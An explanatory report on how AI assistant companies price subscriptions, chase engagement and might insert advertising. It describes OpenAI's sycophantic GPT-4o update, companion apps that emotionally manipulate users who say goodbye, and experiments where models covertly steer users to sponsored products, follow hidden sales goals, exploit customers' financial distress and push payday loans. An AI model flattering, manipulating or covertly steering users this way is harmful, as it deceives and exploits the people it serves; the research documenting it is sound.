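### Broken promises and high prices

Judging by Cursor's figures, surprise seems to have caused much of the anger. The old plan allowed 250 Sonnet requests a month, and the company estimated that $20 covered about 225 under the new one, based on typical usage. A typical Sonnet user therefore lost about 10%, while people who used certain other models gained. A 10% reduction alone would not easily explain why Cursor apologized and gave refunds within three weeks.

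But the change was much bigger for people who made the hardest requests, which cost about ten times as much as simple ones. These users had the most reason to complain and were probably the most likely to get a surprise bill. Their anger could have been about the price, the broken expectation or both.

Anthropic gave weeks of notice, which may explain why it didn't have to apologize in the same way. That would fit the theory that people judge new terms against those they are used to. But two companies are too few to be sure, especially since Anthropic's limits didn't produce unexpected bills. A better test would raise the price equally for two groups of customers after promising only one group that it wouldn't change.

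High prices cause a quieter response, since people who think $200 a month is absurd can simply not buy the plan, but this can still cost a company a lot. Egan and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate how demand depends on price, and 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026) reports their estimate of the price elasticity as about −4.6. At that elasticity, a service that raised its price by 10% would lose about 46% of its paying users, and its subscription revenue would fall by about 41%. The increase would raise revenue only if the service lost fewer than 9.1% of those users.

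If that estimate is roughly right, customers' readiness to leave strongly limits open price increases, but it limits hidden ones less. A company that cuts a monthly allowance by 10% raises the price of each message by about 11%, but the subscription still costs $20. Engadget reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its exact limits. Customers may therefore struggle to notice a small cut or compare allowances across services.

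The temptation to do this is growing. Yumei Dou, whose company analyses the economics of AI, says flat subscriptions are "squeezed from both sides" (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Competition keeps the price down while each customer uses more computing. A company in that position can make heavy users pay for what they use or quietly give everyone less.

### How many subscribers leave

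AI companies lose a large share of their subscribers every year, whether or not they provoke them. Egan and colleagues studied card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and found that between 20% and 45% of customers were still paying a year later. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI kept 77% of new subscribers after one month and about 45% after a year, the best of the four. Netflix and Spotify kept nearly 70% after a year.

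OpenAI's Plus plan already ranked first for retention in data from early 2025, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services*.

YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* shows more subscribers staying, based on emailed receipts from Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those without a Claude subscription were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 72.5% of those who had both. If the first group kept leaving at the same rate, about 65% would remain after a year. This is higher than the card figure partly because YipitData followed existing subscribers, many of whom were already past the early months, when people are most likely to quit. YipitData also warns that it may miss some cancellations.

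None of these figures measures backlash directly. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that card payments don't show why someone chose a service or whether they also use a free account elsewhere. People may cancel because they are angry, because a project has ended, or because the free version has become good enough. Egan and colleagues find that switching rises around major model releases, which suggests that many people leave for something better.

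Ordinary churn is also high enough to hide cancellations made in protest. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI loses about 23% of new subscribers in the first month and then roughly 5% of the remainder each month. If a change of terms made another 1% cancel, an outsider would struggle to distinguish this from normal variation, although ChatGPT would lose a million customers at its present size.

Figures for each plan, before and after a change, would show much more. If ads on Go drive people away, cancellations should rise among Go subscribers when ads reach their country, but not among Plus subscribers there. The published data don't separate the plans. The card data end in April 2026, when OpenAI had just begun to show ads outside the United States. Nearly all the paying customers in the card data were on plans costing $30 a month or less, so they provide very little evidence about the heavy users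 on $200 plans, who complain most about limits and whose departure might save a company money.

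## Designs that prolong use

Many new subscribers soon leave, so OpenAI has a strong reason to build an assistant that people come back to. It can do this by making the assistant more useful, but making the assistant more flattering, more like a friend or harder to say goodbye to may raise usage just as much.

### From a metric to an assistant's behaviour

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalls that some colleagues didn't see why this mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important engagement metric, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI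 employees.

Users' behavior can affect an assistant through its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a model on examples of good answers, then gives it a prompt, scores its answers, and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, and liked by users.

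Whether training makes a model more flattering depends heavily on how much weight it gives to answer quality and to user approval. Suppose someone asks about a bad business idea. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training makes the model more flattering even if nobody intends it.

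User behaviour also affects which version of a model OpenAI releases. Engineers make many versions, discard most after testing their ability and safety, and try the rest on small groups of users. These A/B tests compare ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A version that brings more people back has an advantage, even if nobody knows why they return.

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. This is a better measure than minutes, since a long conversation may only mean that the assistant took ten messages to do what it could have done in one. But it doesn't distinguish people who return every day for praise from those who return for help with work.

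OpenAI made that statement before ChatGPT had ads. The company now has more to gain from long conversations than it did then.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to all users. The update made the model's answers noticeably sycophantic, meaning they were pleasing at the expense of being sound. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

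The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI required no test for sycophancy before release, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Results from OpenAI's other tests and the A/B tests looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred this version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, partly because it was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

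Complaints began right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, two days after the full release, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

Public ridicule from users led OpenAI to withdraw a version of its model even though it brought people back more often. This was easier than withdrawing ads would be, because the flattery was obvious, anyone could share an example, and the company had an older model ready and no advertisers to disappoint.

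The same model pleased the people who tested it and infuriated many others. Those who complained may have been a minority with strong opinions. Or users may enjoy praise until they see in other people's screenshots, rather than in their own chats, that ChatGPT praises everyone just as highly. In either case, a small A/B test would miss the problem, just as a small test of ads misses public anger.

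The withdrawal removed only the worst of the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that Altman also considered too sycophantic, because the company wanted to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't establish how much the flattery contributed, but they suggest why complaints are an unreliable safeguard. ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and someone who believes that is unlikely to complain about being flattered.

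OpenAI's first explanation for the sycophancy, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to announce small updates, since it hadn't announced the one that caused the problem.

### When users wanted GPT-4o back

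On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. People lost the old model as soon as their accounts got the new one (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that a Reddit post calling this "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" got 10,000 upvotes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some people announced they had cancelled their subscriptions.

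The next day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12, OpenAI had restored it for all paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again. Free users who had relied on GPT-4o now had to pay $20 a month to keep using it, so OpenAI's concession also gave them a reason to subscribe.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts with the protest's hashtag, #keep4o, over nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person wrote that the model had been a partner in their creative business and that losing it without notice was a huge blow.

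Lai also tested whether people protested differently when they felt that OpenAI had taken away a choice. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of other posts, but posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. Of the 31 posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", 16 mentioned rights. This fits the theory of reactance, since people were defending a freedom they thought they had. But writing "forced" is already close to complaining about rights, so the two measures may partly overlap. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, which can't represent hundreds of millions of users.

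*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest over GPT-4o reflected grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. It cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal. If so, a company's most engaging model could be the hardest to withdraw. Still, the people in Lai's study who had built their work around GPT-4o had a practical reason to object, and even users who were attached to it may have been right that it helped them.

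Users' complaints pushed OpenAI away from the more engaging model in April and back in August toward that model, which its metrics also supported. Turley told staff in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. By then Altman was promising that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and customers could choose its personality.

OpenAI only partly met the protesters' demands. In September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). People who had won back GPT-4o for its emotional support could therefore still lose it during emotional conversations, when they most wanted it.

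OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary use in ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and feedback from users who protested had shaped the personality of the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The figure is low partly because only subscribers could choose a model, as Thurrott notes in *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in twelve was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 1.2% of subscribers.

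Fortune (2026) estimates the number at about 100,000 people. If all of them had cancelled a Plus subscription, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, or less than 0.2% of its 2025 revenue. The true number may be several times higher, since Fortune assumed only 100 million daily users, but the loss would still have been small. A company can ignore a protest of this size once most people have moved on, even if the rest still feel strongly.

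In October 2026, campaigners were still asking OpenAI to publish GPT-4o itself so that others could run it, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Users objected again in November, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, Blake reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). Some considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. These later objections make it less likely that flattery explains all of the earlier protest. People may object to losing whichever model they are used to, as they do when a company changes its prices.

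### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, provide more direct evidence about designs that prolong use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when someone tries to leave. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a goodbye from the user, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

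The researchers tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. PolyBuzz had the highest rate (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). These five averaged 37.4%. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

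They then tested the effects on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the results.

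| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | Not applicable | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| The companion needs the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |
| The user owes an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
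| The companion has one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |

Some app replies used more than one tactic, and 3.2% simply ignored the goodbye, which the experiments didn't test.

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than a neutral farewell did. The most effective was a hint that Jessie, the chatbot, had one more thing to say, which added between three and four messages and 82 seconds. People sent about 16 times as many messages after this hint as after the neutral farewell, a large ratio because hardly anyone replied to the neutral farewell.

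Curiosity explained much of the effect of that hint. A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. The other tactics worked partly through anger. Angry people sent more messages and wrote more words, but anger didn't explain the extra time they spent. They often stayed just long enough to tell Jessie off, like the person who replied, "You can't stop me".

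Reactance can therefore raise an engagement metric briefly while making people want to leave for good. A message that described grabbing the user's arm added 47 seconds to the conversation, but people who read the same message rated their intention to leave 28 points higher than those who read a neutral one. A company that tracked only messages per conversation would count the angry replies as a success.

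The break-even rule for ads gives a rough idea of whether such tactics pay. Suppose that conversations last 15 minutes, that one in five ends with a goodbye, and that revenue depends on time spent. Grabbing the user's arm at every goodbye would raise total use by about 1%, so losing just over 1% of users would cancel the gain. Hinting at one more thing would raise use by nearly 2%, and it didn't measurably increase people's intention to leave. The arm-grabbing is probably bad for business, but the hint may be quite profitable.

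People rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they didn't mind it enough to want to leave. Backlash might get rid of needy and threatening companions while leaving the most effective tactic in use.

The experiments can't show what people would do over time. Participants in the last one were imagining an app, and a score of 73.8 doesn't mean that 73.8% would quit. No participant heard "one more thing" from the same companion every night for a month, and that repetition might make it far more annoying. De Freitas and colleagues also don't know whether the apps' developers wrote these replies into their instructions, trained the models to produce them or let them arise by accident. A companion's plea to stay is very different from a general assistant's offer to draft one more email, although the offer also arouses interest just as someone is about to leave.

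### Less reactance, more persuasion

The wording of a message affects how much reactance, or resistance to feeling pressured, it causes. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine making an unwise choice, such as buying fast food despite high blood pressure, and telling a chatbot about it. The chatbot either told them bluntly what to do, politely suggested an alternative, or seemed to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself, as when it began to call a large television "less necessary".

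Participants rated the messages on seven-point scales. The polite chatbot caused less anger (1.73) than the blunt one (2.45) or the one with slips (2.39), and it felt less threatening to people's freedom. It was also the most persuasive (3.44, compared with 2.62 for the blunt one and 3.00 for the one with slips). But people found it less surprising, and some described it as boring. The slips seemed more human and funnier, though they felt as threatening to people's freedom as direct orders.

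An assistant can therefore be engaging and irritating at once, as the companion apps were. The three styles didn't differ significantly in how much people said the message caught their attention or made them think, and the study didn't measure whether anyone would have kept chatting. Anger was low throughout, perhaps because the choices were imaginary and the advice was sensible.

The politeness result matters more for monetization. If a polite suggestion causes less resentment and persuades more people, a company can reduce backlash without reducing its influence. An assistant that recommends an upgrade as politely as this one recommended salad might sell more subscriptions than a pop-up and get fewer complaints.

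### Use that people value and use they regret

It is harder to tell whether engaging behaviour keeps people for months. OpenAI's test of HH measured actual return visits, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report how many more people came back, and a short test can't show whether they would have tired of the flattery. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have very long sessions but lose a large share of their users in the long run. ChatGPT kept gaining users after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but OpenAI had by then given its newer models a warmer personality, so the growth doesn't show that warmth is unimportant to users.

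People who stay may also regret it. Someone who spends an hour preparing for a job interview with an assistant will probably be glad they did, but someone who meant to go to bed an hour ago may not be. In the farewell experiments, the hint about one more thing made people more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. Among 250 participants who kept chatting after a manipulative farewell, 75.4% said again that they wanted to leave, so most had clearly stayed longer than they intended. The researchers didn't ask whether anyone regretted staying.

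People who use an AI assistant heavily do not necessarily regret it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. They found that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab stresses that these are correlations. Loneliness may lead people to use ChatGPT more, and some lonely people may be better off for using it. Many of GPT-4o's defenders used it constantly and were certain that it helped them.

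A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users, a week later, whether they were glad they had spent the time. It could also make stopping easier and see who stops. In August 2025, OpenAI began asking people in long sessions whether it was a good time for a break, and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. Two months later, Turley set a goal in a memo to staff of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

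## Commercial steering that users do not notice

Steering that users don't notice provokes no reactance, however much it harms them, because people resist pressure in this way only when they perceive a threat to their freedom. When a companion app pleaded with users to stay, they recognized what it was doing and some of them objected. If an assistant puts a sponsor's hotel at the top of a list without disclosing the sponsorship, the user sees nothing to object to.

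### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people notice commercial steering. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a Kindle book, which they expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles costing $7.40 on average. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time.

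Participants used one of five versions of the shop. In the four with an assistant, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Correct detection | Change in share keeping the book after disclosure |
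|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Assistant that shows sponsored books first but describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
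| Assistant told to persuade people and hide that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Correct detection is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted, averaged over all participants. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books. Telling the assistant to persuade them more than doubled that rate, and the five models were about equally persuasive. The rate was 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, but that difference could be due to chance.

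The models praised sponsored books lavishly in almost every conversation, but they may have succeeded more by talking down the alternatives. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had described the other books flatly or with caveats. The models chose their own tactics, so this is only a correlation. They rarely made outright false claims, so a suspicious user who checked the assistant's claims about the sponsored book would find little wrong, and unenthusiastic descriptions of other books are hard to object to.

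People failed to identify the sponsored books mainly because they didn't suspect bias. When the assistant tried to persuade them without hiding its intent, only 22.3% reported any bias, but about 80% of the books those people named were sponsored. When the assistant hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias, not far above the rate of about 10%, calculated from the published figures, among people whose assistant described every book neutrally.

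The break-even rule for ads shows that the risk of losing users who notice the steering is a weak restraint. Suppose a company earns a fixed commission on each sponsored book. Hidden persuasion led people to choose 52% more sponsored books than neutral descriptions did, so the company could lose about 34% of its shoppers before it earned less. It would still earn more if all of the 14.6% who noticed something left for good. This calculation leaves out the chance that an employee leaks the instruction to a newspaper, which would inform everybody at once.

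### How people reacted when they found out

Salvi and colleagues also measured the effect of disclosure. They let participants keep their book or swap it for $1, then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let everyone choose again.

About 35% of participants initially kept their book, so a five-point drop means that roughly one in seven of them changed their mind. That average includes people who had never picked a sponsored book. If only those who had picked one changed their minds, and they had been as likely as anyone else to keep it, the share in the open persuasion group is closer to one in four. Even so, most people who had wanted a sponsored book still wanted it after learning that the assistant had been instructed to promote it.

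Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance. But participants may also have calmly changed their minds, since learning that a recommendation was paid for is a good reason to think the book suits them less well. The experiment didn't measure anger, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Participants who saw labels reacted just as much as the others, although they had known all along which books were sponsored. Evidently they had not realized from the labels that the assistant was arguing for those books.

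The stakes were also very low. About two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book that typically costs $7, so few can have cared much which book they got. That weakens the researchers' argument that the assistant had created real conviction. People would probably react more strongly if they discovered that an assistant had steered them to a worse mortgage.

A single purchase also can't show how trust in the assistant changes. Participants could reject the book, but they never had to decide whether to use the assistant again or believe its next recommendation. Someone might keep a novel but never again ask that assistant about medicine, or be annoyed and still return the next day. Outside an experiment, people would also rarely get such a clear explanation, and would be more likely to see an accusation online followed by a denial from the company.

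### Ads inside the answer

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that works products into its answers. They asked 179 Americans to use it for about half an hour on everyday tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the response.

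The chatbot advertised products almost eight times in an average conversation, far more often than ChatGPT does. In the groups that got ads, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of those who were shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it; more people asked the chatbot to stop advertising.

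People who got unlabelled ads from GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, gave the highest ratings for helpfulness, credibility and relevance. Each group had only about 30 people, so this is weak evidence that ads improve answers, but it suggests that ads needn't feel intrusive. Once participants knew what the study was about, however, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive. The group with labelled ads also trusted the chatbot less. A company that looked only at its satisfaction scores would conclude that users liked hidden ads.

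Labels also affect where people want ads to go. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared versions of the same answer with the same ad at the start, at either of two points inside, or at the end. The study collected 18,576 judgements on 258 conversations, with and without a label on the ad. People tended to prefer the positions where the ad was harder to notice, and labelling it shifted their preference toward the end of the answer. That supports OpenAI's decision to put labelled ads below the answer. It also means a company that leaves off the label can move the ad into the answer and meet less resistance.

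### Whether models favour sponsors when told to

A company that wanted to steer users would need a model that will do it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as an assistant on a travel site that had sponsorship deals with certain airlines. The system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to the model and which users normally don't see, suggested favouring the sponsors but didn't insist. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could offer a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700.

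Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, according to a summary by the marketing company Goodie. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. FeedBagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* reports that when users had already chosen another option, GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored one 94% of the time.

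Claude and Gemini resisted this mild suggestion better than most models, but when Salvi and colleagues instructed the same versions of both to promote sponsored books, they did so as effectively as the other models. The stakes differed, since a random novel does less harm than a flight at twice the price. Still, a model that does not follow a mild suggestion may follow a direct instruction, and a company that controls the system prompt can make its wording firmer.

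Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two older ones from OpenAI. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but this figure rose to 65% and 71% when two other AI judges scored the same replies. The general finding held regardless, and so did the more surprising one that recommendations depended much more on what the user could afford than on what the company would earn. GPT-3.5 recommended the expensive flight to 10% to 15% of users who had $500 and to about 90% of those who had $200,000, while raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed its recommendations by at most seven points.

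Maier and colleagues then looked for ways users could prevent this. The best method they found was to add a short request for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable choice. This cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten models, and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's two.

The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the request also included an instruction to choose on price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked nearly as well, at 2.4%. The trick is probably less useful for a hotel or a novel, where the cheapest option isn't necessarily the best, and it can't bring back options the assistant has left out. Users also have to suspect a problem before they ask, and most people in the book experiment didn't suspect one.

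The most worrying result came when Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions with a simple keyword search, so a reply that warned against payday loans would have counted as promotion. They checked 30 replies and concluded that such errors were rare. That is a small sample, but even an error rate of one in ten would leave most of the effect.

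### Assistants with a hidden goal

Many businesses now put AI assistants on their websites and can give them sales targets. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions with two options, such as whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher from an airline. They first asked each model which option it would recommend without a target, then made the other option its target, so any shift toward that option had to come from the instruction.

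Some customers also said they were, for example, anxious or very short of money, while others said the opposite. Comparing the two let the researchers see whether a model used the person's weakness as an argument. In the airline example, a model cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the smaller voucher.

Fourteen of the 15 models pursued the target, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money problems to do it. Nine openly available models pushed the option in 13.9% of replies without a target, 54.1% with one, and 69.3% when also offered points for success. Three Gemini models did so in roughly nine replies out of ten. Mentioning financial strain made the open models about ten percentage points more likely to use the customer's situation as leverage. When instructed to hide the target and sound balanced, they pushed the option less often (26.2% of replies), but financial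 strain had just as large an effect.

OpenAI's models pushed the target option less often with each generation. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 66.9% of replies and GPT-5.4-mini in 31.3%, while GPT-6.1-sol never exceeded 2.1%. GPT-5.4-mini advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. A developer can evidently build a model that refuses to work against customers on behalf of the businesses that deploy it, but this doesn't protect users from the developer, which controls the training.

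The scenarios were artificial, covered one reply each and involved no real customers, so the results show what the assistants would say but not whether customers would be swayed. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an adviser with a hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, and people still rated the adviser as helpful.

### What companies are known to do

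Researchers wrote the instructions in all these experiments. The results show that models can steer people and that most models will if told to, but not that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has told them to. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented commercial system that auctions places inside an answer's text. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) stated in March that such advertising had not yet been deployed. Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear in its product listings, and Anthropic promises that Claude's answers will contain no product placement that users didn't ask for.

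EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's October 2026 description of its own ad system. The system turns the conversation into search queries to find ads that might fit, and a specially trained model reads the chat and suggests candidates. Further checks remove ads that are irrelevant, break the rules or have run out of budget. An auction picks the winner and sets the price, and another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. The ad system's services, models and code are separate from those that write the answer, which arrives even if the ad system fails.

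Payment therefore affects which ad appears. OpenAI calls its method a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the standard version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If one advertiser bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, the second wins with a score of 2.7 to 2.0 and pays about $2.22 per click. A rich advertiser can outbid a more relevant one, but it is buying only the ad box below the answer.

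On this account, influence runs only from the conversation to the ads. Search Engine Land reports that Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising work, has said the model has no information about whether an ad is present unless the user asks about it. If the account is accurate, an advertiser has no direct way to change an answer, which is a strong reason not to assume that the experiments describe ChatGPT.

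Outsiders can check whether ChatGPT's ads are kept separate from its answers. An audit by Lurie and her colleagues confirmed that they clearly were, but that separation doesn't show how the answers were produced. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise points out that users can't examine the model's training for subtle changes that favour a product.

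OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT operates also leaves out how the company chooses which model to release. If OpenAI tested two versions and one mentioned products slightly more often, that version would probably lead to more conversations about shopping, where ads are worth more. OpenAI might then release that version if revenue counted at all in the decision, even if nobody had told the model to favour an advertiser. The flattering update of April 2025 reached users in much the same way, through good test results that few people questioned. There is no evidence that OpenAI selects models for revenue, and the company says it optimizes answers for helpfulness, but keeping the code for ads separate would not prevent such selection.

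The separation between ads and answers may also matter less as the ads change. In December 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI was considering sponsored content inside answers, such as mentioning Sephora to someone who asked about mascara, according to Growl's *ChatGPT ads are coming*. OpenAI launched separate ads instead, but says in *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* that it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people. *LERA* (2026) proposes selling space in the answer through an auction, whose winner the model must work naturally into the next few sentences "without mentioning other brands".

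In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as agents people can talk to after clicking an ad. ChatGPT's own answers can remain independent while the user moves on to an assistant that a business sponsors. Many people will welcome the chance to ask questions, and users know about the sponsor because they clicked its ad. But in the book experiment, more than half of the people who had been warned still chose what the assistant was promoting.

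### Labels, laws and audits

American law already covers hidden steering. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC, which enforces it, stated in 2015 that an ad is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about being an ad. A paid recommendation that reads like neutral advice fits that description well. The FTC could also act against a company that promised independent answers and then sold influence over them, so breaking OpenAI's promise could be illegal.

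The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from presenting paid promotion as independent editorial content, and since 2022 it has specifically banned undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and identify who paid for them. But it was written for services that spread users' posts to the public, so how far it applies to a private chat depends on how regulators classify the assistant.

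The EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure and bans AI systems that cause significant harm by distorting people's decisions, whether through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban might cover an assistant that pushes a payday loan on someone who can't pay the rent, but almost certainly not one that talks someone into buying a different novel. Most commercial steering is probably closer to the second case in how much harm it does.

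Most of these rules rely on disclosure, but the experiments suggest that disclosure does little when the assistant itself does the persuading. A label works well on a separate ad box because people can skip the box. When the assistant argues for a product, users learn from the label that someone paid, but not which of the assistant's remarks about other products to discount. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest requiring companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals, which OpenAI says it does voluntarily.

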